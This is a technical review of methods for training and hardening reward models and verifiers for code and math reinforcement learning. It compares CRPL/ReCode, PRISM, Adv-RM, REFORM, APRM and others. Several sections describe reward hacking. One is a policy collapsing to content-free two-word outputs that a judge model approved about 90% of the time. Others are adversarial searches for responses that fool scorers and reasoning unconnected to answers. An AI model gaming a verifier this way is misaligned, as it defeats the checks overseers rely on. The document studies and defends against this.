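| Scorer | LCB-RB | RewardBench code | RewardBench math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (7B) | 53.8 | 43.9 | 65.8 |
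| Trained on numerical scores (7B) | 57.7 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| Trained with CRPL (7B) | 62.6 | 88.6 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.7 | 98.1 | 67.3 |

On LCB-RB, the CRPL model ranks about 137 of the 219 pairs correctly. It nearly matches GPT-4-Turbo, a much larger model, but that mostly shows how hard the test is. Training on deliberate flaws seems to help modestly with natural ones. The CRPL model beats the model trained on numerical scores by about 11 pairs, and chance could explain part of that lead. The lead was larger in the 2025 version, at 58.3% against 47.6%. In that version, the 3-billion-parameter CRPL model got 52.4%, almost the same as its score-trained counterpart.

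Fan and colleagues argue that a model learns more from comparing plans than from predicting scores, because language models are not very sensitive to fine numerical differences. Their experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the score-based model had less varied data as well as a different training target. It was trained only on the original plans, which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct rated from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and never saw the improved or degraded versions. A fair comparison would give it ratings for all three versions.

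Each code pair in *RewardBench* consists of a correct program and a buggy one, often differing by only one or two tokens. Style can hardly help a model tell them apart, so the rise from 43.9% to 88.6% on these pairs is the best evidence that CRPL taught the model to recognise errors. The rise is also a little surprising, because the training data contained plans and no programs. However, the score-based model reached 80.2%, so much of the rise doesn't depend on degraded examples.

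The math result is less convincing. A coding model with 7 billion parameters got all but one of 447 pairs right and beat GPT-4-Turbo by 32 points. Humans wrote the correct reference solutions in this set, and a language model wrote the incorrect ones. *AceMath* (2024), which trains reward models for mathematics, notes that the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, and that this may partly explain accuracies above 95%. CRPL's improving prompt includes removing redundant steps, so the reward model may have learned to prefer concise solutions, which would be enough to score well here. This is a guess, but it fits the results of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 93.5% on math but barely beat chance on LCB-RB.

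*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found almost no correlation between scores on this math set and the performance of policies trained with the reward models. Its replacement, RewardMATH, compares one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, with nine incorrect solutions from various models. *AceMath* reports that most reward models chose the correct solution no more than about 30% of the time. *RM-Bench* (2024) controls for length and layout by giving each response in three styles. In its math set, correct and incorrect responses average 319 and 321 tokens in the shortest style, and both average 720 in the longest. Either test would be more informative about CRPL than the 99.8% figure.

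### One generator or two

In another ablation, Fan and colleagues compared training pairs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct alone with a mixture that also included pairs from Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model. Using Qwen alone worked better, which they attribute to cleaner pairs. This is plausible because CRPL relies on the rewriting model to follow instructions, and a model that is worse at finding gaps in a coding plan or planting subtle errors would produce more mislabelled pairs.

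But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct also wrote every plan in LCB-RB, so a reward model trained only on that generator's plans has had more training text like the test set than one trained on the mixture. Both plans in a pair have the same author, so recognising the author can't identify the better one. Familiarity with how this generator usually lays out sound arguments and makes mistakes could still help the reward model judge them. Some of the gap on LCB-RB could therefore appear even if the Llama pairs were just as clean.

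*RewardBench* is a more independent check because neither generator wrote its examples. If the model trained on pairs from Qwen alone scored higher on the code pairs, that would support the explanation that Qwen's pairs are cleaner. A higher score on the math pairs would be weaker evidence because the right and wrong solutions differ in form. The most direct test would be a second LCB-RB with plans written by Llama. If Qwen's pairs are cleaner, the single-generator model should score higher there too.

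*AceMath* took the opposite approach and sampled four solutions per problem from each of 14 language models to capture a wider range of mistakes. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because *AceMath* labels a solution by comparing its final answer with a reference. A weak generator therefore adds more wrong solutions without making the labels much less reliable.

*AceMath* also suggests that easier negatives can be a better choice than hard ones when labels are noisy. Its answer checker had wrongly rejected some correct solutions. To keep these out of the negatives, *AceMath* ranked the rejected solutions with an existing reward model and drew from the 14 with the lowest scores. This worked better than sampling at random, even though it also removed many of the most convincing wrong solutions.

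### Other ways to make the worse version

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents Crome, the method most similar to CRPL. Crome also has a language model improve or degrade an answer, but on one attribute at a time. It adds neutral pairs, labeled "tie", whose answers differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. A tie can enter the pairwise loss as half a win for each side, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. If the reward model has started to reward a style, training on these pairs counteracts that. CRPL has no equivalent because each of its pairs has a winner.

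In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues made small changes to the wording of benchmark examples, and leading reward models lost much of their accuracy, in some cases falling well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the loss by about half on one difficult set of chat examples and also helped against other kinds of changes.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, make negatives without writing new steps. They start from human-labelled solutions and treat a later step as a wrong continuation of an earlier point. For the share-price problem, "so the answer is 4" would be a negative right after "set the best profit to 0". Their method, PRISM, uses this to expand about 26,000 pairs to 220,000. Both steps come from the same solution, which avoids the traces that an editing model might leave. However,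 the later step may be true, in which case the scorer learns that it came too early rather than how to recognise a false step. This could penalise a policy that sensibly skips routine work.

Agrawal and colleagues also varied the loss and the data separately, which the CRPL comparison did not do. They started with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and tested it on PRMBench, a set of reasoning steps with known errors. The table gives error rates in percent.

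| Training | False positives | False negatives | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.3 | 4.3 | 36.8 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 | 34.1 |
| Single-response loss with added negatives, 132,000 examples | 67.0 | 6.0 | 36.5 |
| PRISM (pairwise loss, added negatives, easier pairs first) | 47.1 | 12.7 | 29.9 |

The added negatives barely helped when training used the single-response loss, and the pairwise loss helped somewhat without them. Most of the improvement came from combining the two. If the same holds for CRPL, a score-based model trained on all three versions would still do worse than the pairwise one. False negatives tripled, so part of the drop in false positives came from stricter scoring, but the mean error also fell.

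Agrawal and colleagues accept that trade because the two errors have different effects when a verifier selects from many samples. Let p be the share of responses that are right and α the false positive rate. If the verifier accepts every right response, the chance that an accepted response is right can't exceed

`p / (p + (1 − p) · α)`

however many samples the policy produces. With p = 0.5, this limit is 59% when α is 0.693 and 68% when α is 0.471. (Those two rates are for single steps, so the figures only illustrate the formula.) False negatives only mean that more samples are needed.

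Before training, PRISM discards every pair in which the model scores the wrong step above the right one, on the grounds that such pairs are too difficult to learn from reliably. This removes many mislabelled pairs, but it works against PRISM's aim because it also removes the wrong steps that the model overrates most.

Chi and Wang change one step in a formal proof and then recompute everything after it, so the later steps agree with the error. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, also has a language model rewrite exactly one step of a correct rollout, but it leaves the later steps unchanged, so one that contradicts the new step could reveal where the edit is. Automatic checks confirm that only one step changed, but not that the new step is wrong. *StructReward* uses these examples to teach error detection and computes its reward separately.

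| Design | Worse version | Basis for the label | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPL | Whole plan rewritten with chosen flaws | Instruction to the rewriting model | Traces of the two prompts |
| Crome | One attribute made worse | Instruction, with an optional filter | Traces of rewriting, reduced by tied pairs |
| PRISM | Later step used too early | Order of steps in the solution | A sudden jump ahead |
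| Chi and Wang | One invalid step, with later steps recomputed | Theorem prover or structural check | Repeated templates |
| *StructReward* | One rewritten step, with later steps unchanged | Instruction, plus a check that one step changed | Conflict with later steps |

Single-step edits can also train a scorer to locate the error, which is harder than judging each step. Chi and Wang gave several language models 100 of their synthetic arguments, each 7 to 10 steps long. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first bad step in only 57.5% of arguments. Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1% and 82.5% on the same measures. CRPL's single score for a whole plan does not show where an error is. But rewriting the whole plan can produce faults that no single step contains, such as a missing case or a poor order of steps.

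A trained scorer may not be necessary for code. In *Reasoning Through Execution*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose a plan and a program, run the program, and then use the test results to criticise and score the plan. Across five models and three benchmarks, a search guided by these scores and the test results raised the share of problems solved by 26.9% on average. The test results give their critic evidence that a CRPL reward model lacks, but each judgement requires running code and generating a written critique. A CRPL model can score a plan in a single pass, which matters when reinforcement learning produces many rollouts. Fan and colleagues also use execution during reinforcement learning, counting the plan's score only when the program passes every test.

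CRPL also chooses its flaws before training starts, so it can't focus on the ones its reward model still misses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead trains a generator to corrupt correct steps in ways that the current reward model accepts.

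## Finding the errors a reward model still accepts and training on them

A developer who lists flaws before training will miss some. One way to find them is to search for wrong responses that the trained scorer accepts. The developer labels these responses wrong, adds them to the training data, retrains, and searches again. Each response found this way is a hard negative for the current scorer.

Labelling gets harder with each round of this loop. Suppose a generator is used to introduce errors into 1,000 correct solutions, and 950 end up wrong while 50 are still correct. If the scorer accepts 10% of wrong solutions and 90% of correct ones, the search returns 95 wrong solutions and 45 correct ones. Labelling them all as wrong makes 32% of the labels false, although only 5% of the candidates were correct. If retraining then cuts the false positive rate to 2%, the same search returns 19 wrong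 solutions and 45 correct ones, and 70% of the labels are false. The published methods differ mostly in how they establish that a response is wrong.

### Responses with no content

Labels are easiest to assign when the response contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered by accident that a verifier can accept such responses. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with a much larger general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the verifier. The verifier received the question, the reference answer and the response, and returned YES or NO. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of the trained policy's outputs were the same two-word heading with no reasoning after it. The verifier approved about 90% of the policy's outputs.

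A verifier can accept an empty response even when it has the answer key. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the key with their own answer instead of the response. Deleting the question from the prompt cut the verifier's false positive rate on empty responses from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, which fits that explanation. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help either. It lowered the average false positive rate for the 72-billion-parameter model from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for a 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 40.4%.

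Zhao and colleagues then trained new verifiers, starting with an existing dataset of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a label. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had produced these labels too, but for ordinary responses, which it judges well. To add negative examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the same questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. For Tim's problem, such a sentence might be "To find Tim's savings, we need the total cost of the new services." They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on all 180,000 examples to produce the Master-RMs, generative verifiers that answer YES or NO without written reasoning.

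The test used ten content-free responses on questions from five benchmarks. None of the ten appears in the added training data. The table gives false positive rates in percent and agreement with people as kappa.

| Verifier | Average false positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
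| The same 7B model, trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| Master-RM (7B) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Master-RM (32B) | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 |

The added negatives account for only a small part of the improvement. Training on ordinary examples had already lowered the 7B model's rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, though a different prompt may have helped. The truncated solutions helped most on NaturalReasoning, where they lowered the average rate from 5.2% to 0.7%. They did little harm elsewhere. On 500 ordinary responses that five of the researchers had judged, kappa was 0.90 with the added negatives and 0.91 without.

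All these tests were offline. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against a Master-RM, so it's unknown whether the collapsed run would have gone better with one. They also did only one round of finding errors and training on them. An automatic search found more patterns that GPT-4o accepted, but they report no such search against Master-RM. A fixed list of patterns is a much easier test than a search. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a search tailored to each judge raised false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, although they treat those rates as an upper bound.

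### Searching with a second reward model

Reward models for general chat have no answer key, and a bad response can be long and fluent. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat disagreement between the reward model they want to repair and a second reward model as a sign of error. In their controlled experiments, the second model differs from the first only in the random order of its training data.

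Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that writes responses the target overrates. Both models' scores are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the target's score beats the average for ordinary responses to the prompt, the searching policy receives

`reward = target score − λ · second score`

A response that doesn't clear the threshold receives a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1.5 with the target and −2 with the second model receives a reward of 21.5, while one that scores 2.5 and 2 receives −17.5. So once a response clears the threshold, the search mostly lowers the second model's score.

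Both parts of this design were necessary. In the controlled experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. To count as a success, a response had to score above average on the target model and very low on the larger one. The full method succeeded on 93% of prompts, compared with 16% when the two scores were weighted equally and 0% without the threshold.

A filter then keeps only responses on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary ones. Disagreement barely correlated with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among responses from the search. Moderate disagreement is therefore poor evidence that a response is bad.

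Bukharin and colleagues pair each response that passes the filter with an ordinary response that scored above average, and label the filtered response as rejected. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and search again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety among the failures.

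Failures can remain after the search ends, because this method misses any bad response that both models overrate. Its labels also contain some errors. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large public reward models, human annotators agreed that the response the search found was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of about 50 pairs. Roughly one label in five was therefore wrong or debatable for two of the models.

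The failures differed between reward models, and responses that exploited one mostly did not work on the others. This supports searching each reward model for failures separately, which takes a lot of compute. Each round takes 192 GPU-hours to train the searching policy and 32 to retrain the reward model, so two rounds increase total training compute from 224 GPU-hours to 672.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, need neither a second reward model nor reinforcement learning for the search. In their method, REFORM, the label depends on which policy wrote the response. One policy learns from a preference dataset, and another learns from the same dataset with every label flipped, so it tends to write bad responses. To find a false positive, REFORM takes the flipped policy's most likely next tokens and has the reward model score the text with each one added.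 It keeps the token with the highest value of

`reward score + α · log(probability of the token)`

and continues until the response is complete. The second term keeps the text fluent. To find false negatives, the ordinary policy proposes the tokens and the search looks for low scores instead. (The printed formula for that case minimises the same sum, which would favour unlikely tokens. A minus sign before α gives the intended effect.) The search relies on scores for unfinished responses, although the reward model learned to score complete ones.

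Pathmanathan and Huang apply the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. This choice is surprising because such pairs hardly change the model, but they cite earlier evidence that these examples strongly influence reward learning. A successful search also turns an easy pair into one that the model ranks wrongly. REFORM is supposed to discard any variant that doesn't reverse the ranking, but the datasets grow by 10%, exactly two variants for every selected pair, as if the filter had removed none.

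Pathmanathan and Huang trained on the variants without human labels. In a separate test, GPT-4 and Gemini judged whether the variants were still good or bad as intended. REFORM clearly beat simpler methods at finding good responses that the reward model scored too low. But random edits and prompts to a language model did about as well as REFORM at finding bad responses that the reward model scored too high. These false positives are the errors that reinforcement learning amplifies, so REFORM's advantage is in finding the less dangerous type of error.

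### A generator that corrupts single steps

Adv-RM and REFORM retrain the reward model between searches. APRM, the method in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trains the searcher and the scorer together. A generator rewrites one step of a correct solution, and a process reward model judges the result. Both are Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and both learn by reinforcement learning from these rewards:

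| Rewritten step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The penalty for leaving a step correct discourages borderline edits. Suppose a crude edit always makes the step wrong, and the reward model accepts it 20% of the time. The generator's average reward for that edit is 0.2. A subtler edit makes the step wrong only 60% of the time, but the reward model accepts 80% of those wrong steps. Its average reward is 0.48 minus a 0.40 penalty for the steps left correct, or 0.08, so training favors the crude edit.

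The errors still become subtler as the reward model improves. In one example, a die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die are doubled, and if it is even, all the even numbers are halved. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll. The first roll is odd with probability 1/3. The chance of a 2 is 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, so the weighted average is 2/9. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out both cases correctly but took their unweighted average, which gives 1/4.

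Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps from reference solutions. The other half are negatives from the current generator and its earlier versions, which keep the reward model from forgetting errors it has already learned to detect. Training alternates between the two models, with five updates to one while the other stays fixed.

Two models that learn from each other can go round in circles, as each adapts to what the other has just stopped doing. APRM counters this with an update rule called optimistic gradient descent-ascent:

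`new parameters = old parameters − η · (2 · current gradient − previous gradient)`

Here η is the step size. The expression in brackets equals the current gradient plus its change since the previous update, and this correction damps the cycling. Two other terms keep each model close to its starting point and keep its outputs varied. In a test with one solver, removing the optimistic update lowered average accuracy by about 6 points, and removing the bonus for varied outputs lowered it by about 4.

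The paper also states a theorem that this procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The proof requires strong monotonicity, a property of both models' gradients taken together. The paper infers this property because the two stabilising terms make each model's objective concave in its own policy. That inference can fail in a game whose rewards don't sum to zero, because each gradient also depends on the other model's policy. If that dependence is strong, it can outweigh the stabilising terms, which have weights of only 0.01 in APRM, compared with rewards of 1.

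The theory also assumes that training can adjust a policy's probabilities freely, whereas real training adjusts the weights of a neural network. In a footnote, the researchers say they don't claim to find the equilibrium. The ablation is therefore better evidence for the update rule than the theorem is. Even a true equilibrium would only make the reward model good at reproducing the labels it learns from.

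A program that the paper calls an oracle assigns those labels. It first checks that the rewritten step resembles the original in length, wording and meaning. It then compares the two steps as formulas or numbers where possible, and looks for invalid algebra, inconsistent units, misapplied theorems and altered quantities.

A step can differ from the original without being wrong. If the reference solution to Tim's problem states that the bundle costs $16, a rewritten step might state that the bundle saves $4. That is true, but comparing the two numbers would show a mismatch. The oracle also can't compare formulas when a step consists only of words. Under the printed rule, a step is wrong only if every check finds a fault, so a step that miscounts dice would be marked wrong only if it also broke the rules of algebra and units. This is probably a misprint, but it leaves the actual rule unclear.

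The paper doesn't compare the oracle's labels with human ones, but it reports that the finished reward model matched human labels on part of PRM800K better than the alternatives did, so the oracle's labels must be of some use. The reward model still accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions didn't hold, an error the oracle is supposed to detect. The researchers suspect that the generator rarely produced such errors.

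### How large APRM's gain is

The main result in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* is an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, which trains process reward models on steps labelled through tree search. The gain comes from using the reward model's scores at test time to guide the search as a solver with fixed weights writes a solution step by step, with up to five samples per step. The experiment covers four solvers and five mathematics benchmarks.

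The printed averages don't support that figure. The table sets them beside the simple means of the five benchmark scores.

| Solver | APRM, printed | APRM, simple mean | ReST-MCTS, printed | ReST-MCTS, simple mean | Gain by simple means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.0 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.0 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.2 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 1.9 |
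| Gemma-3-12B | 58.6 | 52.9 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 1.8 |

The average gain is 2.3 points using simple means and 4.6 using the printed averages, so neither gives 3.4. Different benchmark weights can't explain the Gemma-3-27B results. With that solver, ReST-MCTS beats a prompting method called Tree of Thoughts on four benchmarks and trails it by 0.9 points on the fifth, but its printed average is 7.6 points lower. The paper presents this apparent drop as a sign that ReST-MCTS works less well with larger solvers, but the benchmark scores don't show such a drop.

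APRM's advantage is also uneven. On MATH500, which is closest to the training data, it did not beat ReST-MCTS with any solver. Its largest average gain is 5.2 points, on OlympiadBench. The paper reports a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions, but its scores for that benchmark give a gain of 3.1.

The paper also compares APRM with a baseline trained on hard negatives, which is a more direct check on the value of adversarial search. With the two solvers reported, this baseline averaged 80.0 and 76.2, compared with 83.3 and 81.8 for APRM. A version of Adv-RM adapted to single steps did worse than both, at 76.1 and 59.9. But the adaptation changed the training data and the type of scorer, so this isn't a fair test of Adv-RM.

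### Whether a repair carries over to other errors

A reward model that has learned to reject one kind of failure may still accept another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this with reward models and with models that rank search results. They avoid most of the labelling problem by starting from a simple rule, that a meaningless change to a text shouldn't raise its score. For several kinds of change, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

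`penalty = max(0, score of changed text − score of original)²`

The penalty is zero unless the change raises the score. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether the original was good.

The table gives results, as percentages, for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The first three result columns show how often a search could edit a rejected response until it outscored the better one. The next column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised a good response's score. The last shows ordinary preference accuracy.

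| Extra training | Random edits | Gradient-guided edits | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Random edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided edits | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 | 62.7 |
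| Several methods combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Each method protected best against the type of change it trained on and only partly against the others. Combining methods gave the broadest protection but slightly reduced accuracy. For one type of search-ranking model, training on inserted text made the editing attacks slightly more successful. Paraphrase training did little, although Wu and colleagues had found that it helped with other changes in wording. Wu and colleagues tested fixed transformations, whereas Tamber and colleagues let the search continue until it succeeded or ran out of steps.

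The search could try 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, so even a much-improved model often failed eventually. The number of steps the search took is therefore more informative than its success rate. When the search used plausible word swaps, the combined training barely changed its success rate but raised the average number of steps from 49 to 83.

The rule about meaningless changes is less reliable for mathematics, where changing a single number can correct a wrong answer or a faulty step. A higher score would then be right. Anyone using this penalty on reasoning would have to restrict the edits or check the result.

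Training with REFORM also helped against some changes that its search hadn't produced. Pathmanathan and Huang altered test responses in four superficial ways, such as making them longer. On average, accuracy fell less for the REFORM model than for the ordinary one, although the REFORM model did slightly worse when the change was capitalisation. On unaltered pairs, its accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or by about three and nine pairs out of 512.

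### Policies trained with the repaired scorers

Bukharin and colleagues found that Adv-RM mainly helped in the later stages of policy training. In controlled experiments, the best policy was only a little better than with an ordinary reward model, but its quality held up as training continued. With real preference data, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps. Another method, which uses less compute and adds responses to unrelated prompts as negatives, also did well, though its training runs were less stable.

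Tamber and colleagues compared policies trained with and without their combined method, using Gemini 3 Flash to judge responses to 1,774 prompts. With the stronger of two versions of the repaired reward model, the policy won 46.5% of comparisons and lost 42.5%. With a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. Policies trained with the repaired reward model also stayed closer to the starting model than those trained with the ordinary one. The gains are modest, but a developer who chose between the reward models only by loss on held-out preference pairs would have rejected the repaired one, because its loss was higher.

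REFORM's effects were smaller. Pathmanathan and Huang tried its reward model with PPO, DPO, and choosing the best of 16 responses. Gemini rated the resulting responses slightly less harmful than those obtained with the original reward model. Fluency stayed about the same, and the variety of responses fell slightly with DPO.

These three studies concern chat and safety, so only APRM provides evidence about mathematical reasoning. APRM trained Gemma-3-12B with GRPO, adding its process reward model's scores to a reward for the final answer. The trained policy averaged 56.9 across the five benchmarks, compared with 52.5 when ReST-MCTS supplied the process scores and 49.8 with the final-answer reward alone. These gains are larger than those from guiding a solver. However, the process reward summed the probabilities for all steps, so adding steps could raise a solution's reward. The paper doesn't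 report how long the solutions became.

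## Using the trained model as a reward in reinforcement learning

Coding problems usually come with tests and mathematics problems with an answer key, so a policy can train on outcome rewards alone. Developers add a learned score because outcome rewards often don't distinguish between the rollouts in a group, and because a rollout can pass despite unsound reasoning. The learned score also has errors, so the result depends heavily on how developers combine it with the outcome reward.

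### Groups that give no signal

If each rollout passes with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts in a group get the same result, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, is

`p^G + (1 − p)^G`

If each rollout passes with probability p, the chance that eight rollouts all get the same result is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.1 and 66% when p is 0.95. GRPO learns less from a problem when nearly all its rollouts get the same result, and nothing when they all do. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the size of GRPO's update on a problem is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G rollouts pass. For eight rollouts, this is 0.5 with four passes, 0.33 with one, and zero with none.

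Such groups are common. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged a GRPO run on MATH with eight rollouts per problem and found groups with equal rewards in 58.8% of training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, counted only the problems on which every rollout failed. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, these made up 41.7% of MATH and 79.2% of DAPO-MATH, a harder set. One pass of GRPO training lowered the shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

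### What a pass shows about the reasoning

Fan and colleagues' test of whether sound plans lead to correct code also shows that a pass is weak evidence of a sound plan. GPT-4o-mini judged the plans flawed for 5,051 (62%) of the 8,184 programs that passed, compared with 66% of those that failed. The difference was small but statistically clear in a sample of 33,146 solutions. Sound plans led to passing code 27% of the time and flawed plans 23%. Even if the soundness of the plan caused that whole gap, making every plan sound would raise the pass rate by only about 2.5 points. The judge agreed with people on 91 of 100 cases, so overly strict grading probably doesn't explain the whole 62%.

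*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the rollouts that reached the correct answer in mathematics, across three language models. When one model was trained with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that correct answers to hard problems come from worse reasoning than correct answers to easy ones, and that on some hard problems the reasoning stays poor throughout training.

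Outcome rewards can still produce mostly valid reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) checked 1,768 correct rollouts on formal logic problems from a policy trained with an outcome reward. Of the steps, 94.6% were logically valid, and the earlier steps supported the final answer in 89.4% of rollouts. A model trained directly on correct proofs reached 98.2% and 97.7%. Guessing may earn less reward on these problems than on others.

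A policy may also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks with an outcome reward. They measured how much the reasoning affected the answer by cutting rollouts short at successive points and recording the change in the final answer's probability. They also tested whether the reasoning was sufficient, meaning that another model given only the reasoning would reach the same answer as when it saw the question too. After training, the reasoning affected the answer less on 19 tasks and was less sufficient on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

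### Three ways to combine the rewards

Fan and colleagues compared three formulas for adding the score from their CRPL reward model, which runs from 0 to 1, to an outcome reward of 1 or 0:

- **Addition:** `outcome + process`
- **Soft gate:** `outcome + (share of tests passed) × process`
- **Hard gate:** `outcome + process` if the program passes every test, otherwise `outcome`

ReCode uses the hard gate. Every formula also includes a point for correct formatting, which cancels out when all rollouts earn it.

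Suppose four rollouts for the share-price problem have process scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives their advantages if all four programs fail and if all four pass.

| Process score | All fail: addition | All fail: hard gate | All pass: outcome only | All pass: hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | −0.63 | 0 | 0 | −0.63 |
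| 0.1 | −1.26 | 0 | 0 | −1.26 |

When every program fails, addition gives the largest reward to the wrong reasoning with the highest process score. The rollout that scored 0.9 could be the plan that omits the need to buy before selling, and the update would make that plan more likely. The hard gate does not use the process scores in this case. When every program passes, an outcome reward alone provides no learning signal, while the hard gate favours the plans that the reward model scores higher.

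The soft gate gives only limited protection against overrated plans. If each of the four failing programs passes half its tests, the soft gate halves every process score. GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that is also half as large, so the advantages are the same as under addition. The soft gate helps only when the programs with the most overrated plans also pass fewer tests.

In mixed groups, addition weakens the outcome signal without reversing it. Suppose the rollouts scored 0.9 and 0.7 fail while those scored 0.3 and 0.1 pass. Addition gives the passing rollouts advantages of 1.34 and 0.45 and the failing ones −0.45 and −1.34, so the failing rollout with the higher process score is penalized much less than the other. With the hard gate, the passing rollouts get 1.16 and 0.83, and both failing ones get −0.99.

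The hard gate doesn't protect against the reward model's errors among passing programs. In a group where every program passes, training makes some correct programs less likely purely because of their plans. Dividing by the standard deviation makes even tiny score differences count as much as large ones, and given this reward model's mistakes on LCB-RB, some of those updates will probably favour the worse plan.

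### What ReCode achieved

Fan and colleagues trained three policies with the same CRPL reward model, which had been trained only on coding plans. The table compares ReCode with GRPO using outcome and format rewards.

| Policy and test | Before training | Outcome reward | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, coding average | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics average | 24.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
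| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |

The coding result matches GPT-4-Turbo's 58.4, although that is now an old model. The learned score adds 3.6 points over the outcome reward alone, but the gain is uneven. ReCode leads by 5.0 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but by only 0.3 on the similar MBPP. On LiveCodeBench, the percentages correspond to 46 of 166 problems solved, compared with 39 for the outcome reward, and none of the extra seven is in the hard category.

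In mathematics, the two methods tie at 83.0 on MATH-500. ReCode leads by 4 points on Minerva Math and by two problems on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30. The reward model didn't hurt the mathematics policy even though it was trained on coding plans.

The Qwen3-4B result suggests that the process score can both improve a policy and keep training from making it worse. Outcome-only training lowered this policy's accuracy on medium LiveCodeBench problems from 32.1% to 22.6%, while ReCode kept it at 32.1%. This difference accounts for five of the six problems by which ReCode leads outcome-only training.

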